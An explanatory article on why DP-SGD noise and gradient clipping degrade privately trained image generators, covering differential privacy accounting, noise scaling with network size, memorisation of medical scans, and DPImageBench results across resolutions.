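# Why DP-SGD noise lowers image quality in privately trained generative models, and what has been tried against it

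## Private training of image generators and how image quality is measured

A generative image model is a neural network that learns from a collection of pictures to produce new ones like them. Much of the interest in such models comes from places where the original pictures are hard to share. For example, a hospital that cannot publish its scans could, in principle, train a generator on them and publish its output instead. Differentially private image generation is the branch of machine learning that tries to make this safe. Its standard tool is DP-SGD, a version of ordinary training that limits how much any one image can change the network and adds random noise to every update. The noise protects the people in the pictures, but it also makes the generated pictures blurrier, less varied and sometimes unrecognisable.

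Synthetic images need privacy protection even though none of them is a photograph of a real person, because generators can memorise training examples and reproduce them. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of private synthetic data, calls the opposite view a common and dangerous misconception.

In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained generators on knee MRI, brain MRI, coronary CT and X-ray images. They drew as many synthetic samples from each model as it had training samples, and searched for near-copies with a separate network that still recognises a scan after rotation or flipping. On average, 68.7% of the synthetic samples were copies of a patient's scan, and 37.2% of the training scans were copied. The detector does raise false alarms, since at its threshold about 5% of training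 scans would "match" a real scan that the generator never trained on, but that is far below the measured rates. Small datasets explain part of the result (the coronary CT set had only 242 training volumes), though the model trained on 10,000 X-rays still copied 32.6% of its training images.

These models produced the copies during ordinary sampling, without being attacked. An attacker can go further, as Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *MGE*. They extracted hundreds of training images from pretrained diffusion models by steering them with a classifier that predicts whether an image was in the training set.

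### Differential privacy

A picture on its own cannot be differentially private. Differential privacy (DP) is a property of the procedure that produced it. Take two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra image; these are neighbouring datasets. Now run the same randomised training procedure M on both. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

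Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

D and D′ are interchangeable, so the bound holds in both directions. The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger privacy.

With ε = 1, including one image in the training set can multiply the probability of any result by at most e, about 2.7 (ignoring δ). With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000. Suppose an attacker starts with even odds that a certain patient's scan was in the training set. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's confidence after seeing the trained model is at most 73% for ε = 1 and 99.995% for ε = 10, so the formal guarantee alone gives the patient almost no protection at ε = 10.

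Ponomareva and colleagues nonetheless consider values of ε below ten reasonable and values below one strong. One argument for accepting ε = 10 is that the bound covers a worst case, in which the attacker already holds every other image in the dataset, whereas a real attacker often has only a batch of synthetic images. How much protection that difference adds has to be measured, because it cannot be determined from ε. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of generator at the same privacy budgets and reports that diffusion models consistently leaked more about which images were in the training set.

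The other number, δ, is the amount by which a probability may exceed the bound set by ε. A procedure that publishes each record with probability δ and does nothing else satisfies the definition with ε = 0, but it leaks δN of N records on average. So δ has to be well below 1/N. In *DPImageBench* (2025), a benchmark that reruns twelve private image-generation methods under common conditions, Gong, Li and colleagues set δ to 1/(N log N), which is about two in a million for 45,000 images. They note that many earlier papers used 10⁻⁵ regardless of dataset size. For the largest dataset in their benchmark, with 269,538 training images, 10⁻⁵ is more than 1/N.

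The strength of the guarantee at a given ε depends on two details of the definition. Some papers define neighbouring datasets by replacing an image instead of adding or removing one, which makes the guarantee roughly twice as strong for the same ε. The protected unit is also usually the image rather than the person, so if one patient contributed two scans, that patient's effective ε is about double the stated one.

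Most private training uses the Gaussian mechanism, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σΔ to every coordinate of a number or vector f(D) before releasing it. Here σ is the noise multiplier, and Δ is the sensitivity, the largest distance by which f can change between neighbouring datasets. For ε below 1, σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε is enough for (ε, δ)-differential privacy. With δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 0.5, that gives σ ≈ 9.7, and halving ε doubles it. If f counts the scans that show a tumour, one scan changes the count by at most 1, so the noise has a standard deviation of 9.7 however many scans the hospital holds. That is large relative to a count from a hundred scans but very small relative to one from a hundred thousand.

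Training a network uses the data thousands of times, and the privacy loss accumulates. Composition rules bound the total. The simplest rule adds up the budgets of the individual steps, so 1,000 steps at ε = 0.01 give a total of ε = 10. A sharper theorem bounds the total ε of T steps by √(2T ln(1/δ′))·ε + Tε(e^ε − 1), in exchange for a small extra failure term δ′. With δ′ = 10⁻⁵, this bound is about 1.6 for the same 1,000 steps of the same training. Privacy accounting, the calculation of a training run's total budget, uses still tighter bounds and takes into account that each step uses only a random sample of the data. In parallel composition, where procedures run on separate parts of a dataset that share no images, the total is the largest of the individual budgets, not their sum.

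The last property is post-processing, which means that anything computed from a private output, without using the original data again, keeps the same privacy guarantee. A hospital that has trained a generator privately can therefore draw a million images from it, and other laboratories can train any model on those images, under the original privacy budget.

### Three kinds of generator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which turns a vector v of random numbers into an image, and a discriminator, which scores how real an image looks. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to score real images high and generated ones low, and updating the generator so that its images score higher. The discriminator's updates increase the quantity E[log Dis(x)] + E[log(1 − Dis(Gen(v)))], where x is a real image, and the generator's updates decrease it. After training, the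 discriminator is discarded, and the generator produces each image from a new random vector in one pass. Only the discriminator takes real images as input, so if its training is private, the generator's updates count as post-processing and add no privacy loss, as Sebag and colleagues explain.

A diffusion model trains a single network to remove noise, which is part of the model and separate from any noise added for privacy. Each training step takes a real image x₀, picks a random timestep t, and mixes the image with Gaussian noise e to give x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · e. The factor ᾱ_t shrinks as t grows, so later timesteps contain more diffusion noise and less of the image. The network receives x_t and t and predicts e, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction. Sampling starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the network to remove a little of the predicted noise until an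 image remains. Training takes many steps, and under composition each one uses up privacy. *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (Ghalebikesabi, Berrada and colleagues, 2023) compares a standard diffusion model trained for 800,000 steps on a set of small photographs with a classifier trained for fewer than 80,000 on the same set. The network that generates the images is also trained directly on the private images, with no second network in between.

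A latent diffusion model runs the same process on compressed images. It relies on an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one shrinks an image to a smaller array of numbers (the latent) and the other rebuilds the image from it. The autoencoder is trained first, and the diffusion network then learns to denoise latents instead of pixels. To generate an image, the model denoises a random latent and decodes the result once at the end. Training and sampling both take less computation because the arrays are smaller. Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text descriptions, is a well-known example. For a privacy guarantee to hold, the autoencoder must have been trained on non-private images or trained privately itself.

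### Measuring the images

The usual score for generated images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It uses Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The evaluator passes real and generated images through this network, records the activations of a late layer as a list of features for each image, and fits a Gaussian distribution to each of the two sets of features. With means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices M₁ and M₂,

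FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(M₁ + M₂ − 2(M₁M₂)^(1/2)).

A lower score is better, and a score of zero means that the two Gaussians are identical. The first term grows when the average features of the generated images differ from those of the real images. The second grows when the features vary too little, too much or in the wrong combinations.

Several factors can change the FID even when the generator stays the same. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues name two, the number of samples and the version of the Inception network. The FID uses large covariance matrices, and the error from estimating them with few images tends to raise the score, so 5,000 images will usually score worse than 50,000 from the same model. The resizing method also affects the score. Inception-v3 normally takes inputs of 299 by 299 pixels, so 28-by-28 images have to be enlarged about tenfold on each side, and different interpolation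 methods yield different features. The network learned its features from ImageNet by classifying objects and animals in colour photographs, and there is no particular reason why those features should capture what matters in a grey handwritten digit or a slide of lymph tissue.

FID does not penalise copying, which is a problem when evaluating private generators. The best possible FID is zero, and a model that returned its training set would score close to that despite exposing all the training data.

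FID also combines realism and variety in one score, while precision and recall measure them separately. In the version that Gong and colleagues use, precision is the share of generated images that lie within a set distance of some real image in the Inception feature space, and recall is the share of real images that have a generated image equally near. On one set of photographs at ε = 10, their DPGAN (a GAN whose discriminator is trained with DP-SGD) had the highest precision of any method in the benchmark, 0.67, but a recall of only 0.01. Most of its images were close to real ones, but they covered almost none of the variety in the real data.

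Downstream accuracy measures how useful the generated images are for training a classifier. The evaluator trains a classifier on generated images alone and tests it on real ones. The result can disagree with FID, since a classifier can learn from poor-looking images as long as they keep the classes distinct. The evaluator must also choose which version of the classifier to report. For five of the twelve methods in the benchmark, the original evaluations made that choice on the private test set, which inflates the score and breaks the privacy guarantee, because the choice depends on private images. Gong and colleagues tested two alternatives that avoid both problems at ε = 1. Choosing the classifier by its accuracy on synthetic images lowered the reported accuracy by 4.48% on average. Choosing it on a separate set of real images, with noise added to the count of correct answers, lowered it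 by 1.33%. By parallel composition, the second option uses no extra privacy budget, since the separate set shares no images with the training set.

Scores from different papers are rarely comparable because papers differ in network architecture, privacy accounting, public training data, tuning effort and the classifier they use for evaluation. DPDM, a diffusion model that Dockhorn and colleagues trained with DP-SGD, has an FID of 97.7 on the CIFAR-10 photographs according to Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, and one of 110.1 in the benchmark. Downstream accuracy is also hard to compare across papers. On Camelyon, a set of tissue scans, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues reached 91.1% with a classifier trained only on private synthetic images, while a classifier trained on the real images reached 87.7% in the benchmark. The same team cites 96.5% as the best result from real data in its own setting,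 so the higher score does not show that the synthetic scans were better than the real ones. Comparisons within one paper, with everything else held fixed, are much more reliable.

### The test datasets

Researchers in this field mostly use public datasets and treat them as if they were private. The table gives the sizes and resolutions of the five that recur, as used in the benchmark of Gong and colleagues.

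| Dataset | Contents | Images in total | Images for training | Resolution | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 70,000 | 55,000 | 28×28, grey | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Items of clothing | 70,000 | 55,000 | 28×28, grey | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 60,000 | 45,000 | 32×32, colour | 10 |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities | 182,732 | 145,064 | 128×128, colour | 2 |
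| Camelyon | Lymph-node tissue | 337,340 | 269,538 | 64×64, colour | 2 |

Resolution is a poor guide to how difficult a dataset is. CIFAR-10 images are barely larger than MNIST digits, yet Ghalebikesabi and colleagues describe CIFAR-10 as considerably harder than MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CelebA, because its objects appear in many orientations, under varied lighting and against cluttered backgrounds. Faces and digits vary much less from one image to the next. CelebA also has more than three times as many images as CIFAR-10, and the same amount of noise does less damage when the dataset is larger. CelebA's resolution needs checking in each paper because it varies. The earlier successes that Ghalebikesabi and colleagues list used faces shrunk to 32×32, a sixteenth of the pixels in the benchmark's version.

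## How DP-SGD adds noise, and why the noise grows with the network

A neural network's output depends on its parameters, and an image generator has millions of them. Each training step computes a gradient, a vector with one entry per parameter that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a short distance the opposite way. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the average gradient over a small random batch of images. A single image's gradient can be any length, so this average has no fixed sensitivity, which the Gaussian mechanism needs to guarantee privacy.

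*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) introduced DP-SGD, which adapts earlier private versions of SGD to deep networks. The algorithm limits each training example's influence and adds noise at every training step. Adding noise once, to the finished parameters, would be simpler, but Abadi and colleagues decided against it because there is generally no useful, tight bound on how far one example can move those parameters, and noise large enough for the worst case would make the model useless.

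### One training step

One step of DP-SGD runs as follows, where N is the number of training images, B the intended batch size, C the clipping norm, σ the noise multiplier and η the learning rate.

1. Put each training image into the batch independently with probability B/N, so that the batch holds B images on average.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of the loss separately for each image i in the batch.
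3. Replace each gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C). A gradient no longer than C stays as it is, and a longer one keeps its direction but shrinks to length C.
4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add σCz, where z is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, one for each trained parameter.
6. Divide by B.
7. Multiply the result by η and subtract it from the parameters.

The noisy gradient that comes out of the sixth step is

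(1/B)(sum of clipped gradients + σCz).

Adding or removing one image changes the sum by at most C, so the sensitivity is C and the Gaussian mechanism requires noise with standard deviation σC in every coordinate. Everything after the fifth step is post-processing, so using a more complex update rule such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's update using past gradients, does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

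Ordinary training often clips gradients too, for stability, but clipping the average is usually enough there. This would work poorly for privacy, because one image could still change the result by up to 2C. If its gradient were a million times longer than all the others, the average would point almost exactly along it, and shortening the average to C would not change that direction. If each image's gradient is clipped separately, one image can change the average by only C/B.

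Abadi and colleagues also introduced the "moments accountant", a method for tracking privacy loss during training. The privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of an outcome under two neighbouring datasets, and it is random because the noise is random. The method bounds the moments of this loss at each step, on a logarithmic scale so that the bounds add up, and converts the total to (ε, δ) once, at the end. With B/N = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives ε = 1.26 after 10,000 steps, whereas the general composition theorem gives 9.34.

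### The length of the noise

Each of the d entries of z has a mean square of 1, so the squared length of z averages d, and its length is close to √d. For large d it hardly varies. With 4.2 million parameters, z is about 2,049 long, give or take one or two. After the division by B, the noise in one step therefore has length

σC√d / B.

The signal is the average of the clipped gradients from a batch of B images. Each gradient has length at most C, so their average does too. The noise is therefore at least σ√d/B times as long as the signal. This minimum ratio does not depend on C, so choosing a smaller clipping norm does not improve it.

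DP-SGD has to add noise in all d directions because an extra image could move the gradient sum in any of them. The privacy guarantee depends only on the noise along the direction in which the image moves the sum, where the standard deviation is σC regardless of the network's size. A larger network therefore needs noise in more directions, but not a larger σ, for the same privacy budget.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues trained a diffusion model with 4.2 million parameters on MNIST, from scratch and at ε = 10, using batch size B = 4,096 and noise multiplier σ = 2.852. The signal at each step is the average of the clipped gradients, which can be no longer than the clipping norm C. The noise is 2.852 × √4,200,000 / 4,096 ≈ 1.4 times as long as that maximum. The actual signal must have been shorter, since it reaches C only if every image in the batch has a gradient of at least that length and all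 the gradients point the same way. If the signal had length C/10, the noise would be 14 times as long as the signal.

With 80.4 million parameters and the same σ and B, the noise would be about 6.2 times the largest possible signal. This figure is hypothetical. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues trained networks of that size, but they used batches of 16,384 images and pretrained on public data first.

In a space with millions of dimensions, a random noise vector is almost perpendicular to the true gradient. At a noise-to-signal ratio of 1.4, the noisy gradient points about 55 degrees away from the true one, and at 6.2 about 81 degrees away, so most of each step is perpendicular to the true gradient. Along the true gradient, the noise has a standard deviation of only σC/B, or about 0.0007C in the MNIST recipe. The main dispute about network size is over how much harm the perpendicular noise does.

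The length of the DP-SGD noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, d. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) gives it as σC√d, before the division by B. *Differentially Private Diffusion Models* (Dockhorn, Cao and colleagues, 2022), which introduced DPDM, states twice that the length grows linearly, and offers this as a possible reason why its smaller networks did better. Only the squared length grows linearly. Going from DPDM's network for faces, which has 1.8 million parameters, to one with 80.4 million multiplies the parameter count by 45 but the noise length by only 6.7. Larger networks still receive more noise, so noise could still explain why the smaller ones did better, but a linear rule would greatly overstate the increase.

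### What builds up over a training run

Training can succeed even when the noise exceeds the signal at every step, because the noise vectors of different steps are independent and largely cancel. Suppose the signal keeps the same direction and has the maximum length C throughout. After T steps of plain DP-SGD with a constant learning rate, it has moved the parameters by ηTC. The T noise vectors add up to another Gaussian vector, with a length of only ησC√(dT)/B. The accumulated noise over the accumulated signal is therefore

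σ√d / (B√T).

The MNIST recipe runs for 4,000 steps. Dividing by the square root of that number, about 63, lowers the ratio from 1.4 to about 0.02. This figure is idealised, but it shows why training can still work when the ratio is above one at each step.

It might seem to follow that training for longer always helps. But every step uses up privacy budget, and at a fixed ε more steps require a larger σ. Abadi and colleagues proved that their algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

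σ ≥ c₂ (B/N) √(T log(1/δ)) / ε,

where c₂ is a constant. Their own figures show the square root at work. With σ fixed at 4, quadrupling the number of steps from 10,000 to 40,000 raised ε from 1.26 to 2.55, which is almost exactly double. Putting the smallest allowed σ into the ratio above gives

accumulated noise / accumulated signal ≈ c₂ √(d log(1/δ)) / (Nε).

The batch size B and the number of steps T both cancel. A larger batch reduces the effect of the noise, but each image then takes part in more steps and needs more noise to protect it. Taking more steps averages out the noise, but each step then has to be noisier. This leaves √d/(Nε), apart from the constant and the slowly changing δ term. Doubling the number of images, doubling ε, or using a network with a quarter of the parameters would halve it.

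With this scaling, the noise would grow from 2% of the signal's length in the MNIST recipe to about 20% at ε = 1. If the network also had 80.4 million parameters, the noise would be about as long as the signal, even with the signal at its maximum length.

The cancellation depends on σ not being too small. The theorem of Abadi and colleagues covers only budgets with ε < c₁(B/N)²T, for another constant c₁, and its formula greatly underestimates the noise needed once σ falls well below 1. If the MNIST recipe used batches of 60 images instead of 4,096, scaling σ in proportion would lower it from 2.85 to 0.04. An image in the batch could then shift the sum by 24 standard deviations of the noise, and an attacker who knew the other images would easily detect it. Over 4,000 steps, 98% of the images would enter a batch at least once and be exposed in this way. The real σ therefore has to stay much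 higher, which leaves the small batch with more noise relative to its signal. This is one reason large batches help in practice.

The formula also assumes a steady signal, but in real training the gradients shrink and change direction as the network improves, while the noise added at each step stays the same size because σ and C are fixed. Ordinary training handles late fluctuations by lowering the learning rate towards zero. Abadi and colleagues write that they never needed to lower theirs that far, because private training never reaches a regime where doing so would be justified. However, where the loss is steeply curved, later gradients push the parameters back after the noise has displaced them, which limits how much the noise builds up. The formula is therefore best read as a guide to how the damage scales.

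### Comparison with proven limits

The same expression appears in a lower bound for convex problems, where every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Bassily, Smith and Thakurta, 2014) assumes that the parameters lie in a region of diameter 1 and that each example's loss changes by no more than the distance the parameters move. It proves that, on some datasets, every (ε, δ)-private algorithm ends with a total loss at least on the order of √d/ε above the optimum (or N, if that is smaller). Dividing √d/ε by N gives √d/(Nε) per example.

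The bound holds even for linear losses. Minimising a linear loss privately is closely related to privately publishing the averages of d attributes, and the proof builds on earlier limits for that task. The paper also shows that a noisy form of gradient descent reaches the bound up to logarithmic factors, so in the worst case no private algorithm can do much better than DP-SGD.

If the loss is also strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least at some minimum rate in every direction, the unavoidable excess per example is on the order of d/(N²ε²). This is the square of the general expression, √d/(Nε), so it is smaller whenever that expression is below one. In both cases, a larger dataset offsets a larger number of parameters.

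It is less clear how far this applies to image generators, because their losses are not convex and a lower bound of this kind concerns the hardest dataset, which may not resemble photographs or tissue scans. More recent analyses of DP-SGD still find that privacy noise adds an error that grows with d. In *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* (2025), the leading term from the privacy noise is proportional to √d/√T for a fixed noise level, as in the accumulated ratio before accounting. *Escaping Iterative Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) derives a lower bound for DP-SGD in linear regression. Both of its terms increase with d. One is d/N, the ordinary error of estimating d numbers from N examples, and the other comes from the privacy noise.

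### Clipping bias

Clipping introduces an error that, unlike the noise, does not average to zero. Suppose a model has a single parameter x and ten training images, and the loss on each image is ½(x − a)², where a is the best value of x for that image. For nine ordinary images a = 0, and for one rare image a = 10. The average loss is lowest at x = 1. DP-SGD clips each image's gradient, x − a, to a maximum size C, here set to 1. Near x = 0, clipping leaves the nine ordinary gradients unchanged but shrinks the rare image's gradient from about −10 to −1. The clipped gradients sum to 9x − 1, so training settles at x = 1/9. Clipping has therefore reduced the rare image's effect on x by almost nine tenths, even before DP-SGD adds any noise.

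*Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (2020) gives similar small examples in which clipping alone keeps training from reaching the optimum. This happens because DP-SGD clips each image's gradient separately before averaging them, which shortens some gradients and not others and so changes the direction of their average. *Clip21* (2023) explains that when there is only one function to minimise, clipping only shortens the steps, so gradient descent still converges.

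More training does not remove the bias that clipping causes. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) proves that this bias, measured in squared gradient length, can be as large as min(v², v⁴/C²), up to constants, where C is the clipping threshold and v measures how widely the gradients of individual images spread around their average. The bias cannot be avoided in general. In the paper's experiments, smaller steps did not remove it, although they helped when there was no clipping. A larger C reduces the bias but increases the noise. Raising C from v to 10v, for example, cuts the bound to a hundredth and makes the noise ten times as large.

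*DP-SGD with weight clipping* (2023) measured the effect of gradient clipping on two small non-image datasets. As the models converged, the average clipped gradient became shorter but moved further from the true average gradient. By the end, this error was significant, and the models settled at a point other than the true optimum.

In practice, though, small clipping norms often work well. Dockhorn and colleagues found that C = 1 suited all their diffusion models, that lowering it further had little effect, and that raising it made results significantly worse. This roughly matches the formulas. Once C is below the length of nearly every gradient, clipping makes nearly all of them equally long. Lowering C further then shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor, which Adam largely undoes. When C is well above the typical gradient length, raising it further adds noise without strengthening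 the signal. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues used C = 0.001 because their diffusion models' gradients were usually short, especially during fine-tuning.

*Automatic Clipping* (2022) also gives a theoretical reason to worry less about bias. It shows that a version of DP-SGD can reduce the true gradient to zero despite clipping, if the gradients of individual images are distributed symmetrically around their average. Each gradient far from the average is then matched by another equally far away in the opposite direction, and clipping shortens both by the same amount.

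Symmetry is most likely to fail for rare images. The network fits common images early, and their gradients become short. Images that it still fits badly have the longest gradients, so clipping shortens those the most. If these images form a distinct minority, no gradients in the opposite direction balance them. In a generator, unusual poses, backgrounds or tissue types will probably appear less often in the output as a result. This is an inference from how clipping works, not a measurement on image generators.

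The noise also makes small groups harder to learn. If 1% of the training images share a feature, they can supply at most about 1% of the largest possible signal, but the noise stays the same. In effect, the size of the group replaces N in √d/(Nε). For a group of 600 images in the MNIST recipe, the accumulated ratio would be about 2.3 instead of 0.02. Some of this loss is unavoidable with privacy, because a model that clearly reproduced a one-off image would reveal that the image was in the dataset. The avoidable loss from clipping bias is in groups of hundreds or thousands of images, which a private model could in principle learn.

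### Do all the directions matter?

The √d in these formulas weights every direction equally, including those in which moving the parameters barely changes the loss. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* that this can greatly overstate the harm. They wanted to explain why large pretrained language models were doing well under DP-SGD, often better than small ones, when theory predicted that large models would do worse.

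If the gradients lie almost entirely within k directions, the noise within those directions has length σC√k/B. In the MNIST recipe, with k = 100, that would be 0.007C, compared with 1.4C for the noise across all directions. The rest of the noise still moves the parameters, but in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

Li and colleagues made this precise for convex losses. For each k, let G_k be the greatest length that the average gradient can have outside the best choice of k directions. G₀ is then the greatest length of the whole gradient, and G_k falls as k rises. If it falls at least as fast as G₀k^(−c) for some c above ½, the excess loss of DP-SGD is at most on the order of

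G₀D (√log(1/δ) / (εN))^(2c/(1+2c)),

where D is the distance from the starting point to the optimum. The number of parameters does not appear. A slower fall in G_k still has a price. For c = 1 the exponent is 2/3, so the error shrinks more slowly as the dataset grows than the 1/N in the standard bound. The gradients may have some component in every direction, as long as most of these components are small. DP-SGD needs no modification to benefit, and nobody has to know which directions matter.

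One experiment tested the theory by using DP-SGD to estimate a kind of median from 10,000 data points at ε = 2, while increasing the dimension of the problem. The error grew with the dimension when all directions affected the loss equally, but stayed almost constant when their effect fell off quickly, even though the gradients still had components in every direction.

In their second experiment, they fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences at ε = 8. They trained about 7 million of its parameters and reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 92% without privacy. They then saved the average clipped gradients from 2,000 steps, before adding noise, and found that a few directions accounted for most of the variation. When they trained again and kept only the part of each gradient in the top 100 directions, the model did as well as before, even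 though they still added noise to all 7 million parameters. So almost all of the useful signal lay in 100 directions, and the noise in the others did little harm.

Li and colleagues call their experiment an incomplete validation of their condition and leave other models and tasks to future work. Their result applies to unconstrained problems, which are the usual case for neural networks. They note that the older limits persist for problems confined to a bounded region, even when the gradients occupy few directions.

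For image generators, the difference between fine-tuning and training from scratch may matter more. A pretrained model has already learned most of what it needs, and adapting it may take changes in only a few directions. Li and colleagues point out that image classifiers with 10 to 20 million parameters lose a lot of accuracy when DP-SGD trains them from scratch. They also cite earlier work in which the gradients of convolutional image classifiers settled into a small and fairly stable set of directions. But a generator's gradients may be less concentrated, because it has to learn shapes, colours and textures rather than output one label per image. Also, a direction that is flat near the current parameters may not stay flat if random drift carries the network far from them.

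Larger networks do not always do worse under private training. In 2016, Abadi and colleagues found that adding hidden units to a private MNIST classifier did not lower its accuracy, which they called somewhat counterintuitive. *Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime* (2024) disputes the common belief that more parameters hurt private training, and tests a two-layer MNIST classifier at sizes from about ten thousand to ten million parameters. It also cites private classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without public data, which improved with size after careful tuning of the training settings.

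By contrast, *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that raising σ from 0.1 to 0.9 did more harm in larger models, and that DP-SGD did not always converge, particularly with models such as Llama 2. These results come from fine-tuning, where the argument of Li and colleagues should be strongest. DPDM's smaller networks also did better than its larger ones when trained from scratch.

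If only a few gradient directions matter, one can also remove the noise in the others. *AdaDPIGU* (2025) traces this idea to a 2020 method that finds the main directions from a small public dataset. *Differentially Private 2D Human Pose Estimation* (2025) applies it to images of people. It computes the top k directions from public images similar to the private ones, runs the usual DP-SGD step, and keeps only the part of the noisy gradient that lies in those directions. This projection is post-processing, so it does not change the privacy guarantee. It reduces the noise length from σC√d/B to σC√k/B, but it also removes any signal outside those directions, so the method depends on how closely the public images match the private ones.

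This approach does not remove clipping bias. *PCDP-SGD* (2023) projects each gradient onto the main directions before clipping, so that components outside them don't use up part of the allowed length C. Its error bound has √k instead of the usual √d, but still includes a separate term for clipping bias. The other limitation is the need for public data, since a hospital with an unusual kind of scan may find none that is similar. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* addresses that case with TP-TopK, which trains from scratch on a reduced set of coordinates without public data.

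## Measured losses across image resolution, network size and privacy level

The expression √d/(Nε) predicts that private training works worst with large networks, small datasets and small privacy budgets. It has no term for image difficulty. Checking it against real generators requires running many methods under the same conditions, and DPImageBench is the broadest such comparison.

### The benchmark

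Gong and colleagues built DPImageBench because papers in this field used different networks, public data and evaluation rules. It covers twelve methods. Seven train a network's parameters with DP-SGD: DPGAN and the diffusion models DPDM, PDP-Diffusion (the method of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues), PrivImage, DP-LDM, DP-LoRA and DP-FETA. The other five add noise elsewhere. DP-MERF and DP-NTK add it to a summary of the images' features, DP-Kernel to the training loss, and GS-WGAN to the gradient passed from the discriminator to the generator. Private Evolution trains nothing on the private images. It uses them to vote for the best outputs of a pretrained generator and adds noise to the votes.

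The benchmark treats seven datasets as private. Five were described earlier, and the other two are CIFAR-100, which is as large as CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and EuroSAT, which has 27,000 satellite photographs of ten kinds of land use. Gong and colleagues shrink all images larger than 32×32 pixels to that size, except in the resolution experiment, so most results for CelebA and Camelyon are for very small images.

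The denoising network in every diffusion model and the standard GAN generator each have 3.8 million parameters, and the discriminator that the generator trains against has 1.6 million. The seven DP-SGD methods all use batches of 4,096 images and take the same number of steps on a given dataset, from 842 on EuroSAT to 3,974 on CelebA, so the noise added at equal ε is about the same for all seven.

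The methods also differ in their training data. PDP-Diffusion, PrivImage, DP-LDM and DP-LoRA start from networks pretrained on ImageNet, while DPGAN, DPDM and DP-FETA learn from the private images alone. Gong and colleagues kept the default settings in each method's published code and note that tuning could improve the results.

### Inflated accuracy in earlier work

The five original evaluations that chose their downstream classifier on the private test set were those of Private Evolution, GS-WGAN, DP-LoRA, DP-FETA and PrivImage. At ε = 10, choosing on synthetic images instead lowered accuracy by 3.00 percentage points on average, and choosing privately on separate real images lowered it by 1.12. Both reductions are smaller than the ones reported earlier for ε = 1, so choosing on the test set made the accuracy lost to stricter privacy look slightly smaller than it was.

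The smaller figures are the better estimate of the inflation. Synthetic images differ from real ones, so a classifier that scores well on them can do badly on real data. When Gong and colleagues used synthetic images to choose classifiers at ε = 1, accuracy fell by 21.2 points for DP-Kernel on EuroSAT and by 50.8 points for DP-LoRA on MNIST. Accuracy in the same two cases rose by 2.0 and 5.6 points when they chose classifiers privately on real images.

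Those rises are odd because the starting figure was already the best test-set score of any version of the classifier. A higher score presumably comes from a separate training run. If so, retraining the classifier can change its accuracy by a few points, and gaps of a point or two between benchmark entries mean little.

An inflation of about one point is also small compared with the losses from private training. At ε = 10, a classifier trained on DPDM's synthetic images reaches 36.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.1% for one trained on real photographs.

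### Resolution

Gong and colleagues tested the effect of resolution on CelebA at ε = 10. The table shows five of the methods. The averages cover thirteen entries, with DP-LDM counted twice because the benchmark runs it with and without an autoencoder.

| Method | FID at 32×32 | FID at 64×64 | FID at 128×128 | Accuracy at 32×32 | Accuracy at 64×64 | Accuracy at 128×128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
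| DPDM | 28.8 | 106.7 | 210.8 | 91.8% | 78.7% | 71.1% |
| PrivImage | 11.3 | 23.6 | 106.3 | 92.0% | 91.3% | 61.2% |
| DP-LDM | 40.4 | 110.7 | 156.1 | 92.4% | 90.2% | 83.6% |
| DPGAN | 31.7 | 395.0 | 320.2 | 89.2% | 61.8% | 39.9% |
| Private Evolution | 22.0 | 26.8 | 59.4 | 74.2% | 70.2% | 68.9% |
| Average of all entries | 87.5 | 188.4 | 218.4 | 84.0% | 76.6% | 65.6% |

The first average includes a doubtful FID of 346.6 for DP-NTK. In the paper's main results, the FID for the same setting is 227.8, which would lower the average to about 78.

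The averages also understate how much DP-SGD worsens as resolution rises, because several of the other methods already do very badly at 32×32. For the eight entries that apply DP-SGD to network parameters, the average FID is about 25 at 32×32, 129 at 64×64 and 181 at 128×128.

The classifiers in this test predict whether a face is labelled male or female, and always choosing the more common label would give about 61% accuracy. PrivImage's images at 128×128 are therefore useless for this task, although their FID is the lowest of any DP-SGD method at that size. DP-LDM has a worse FID there but reaches 83.6% accuracy.

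A longer noise vector cannot explain these losses. Gong and colleagues used the default network of 3.8 million parameters at every resolution, so d did not change. The published settings also list the same batch size and number of steps for all CelebA resolutions. At the same ε, the noise vector at each step was therefore equally long for small and large images.

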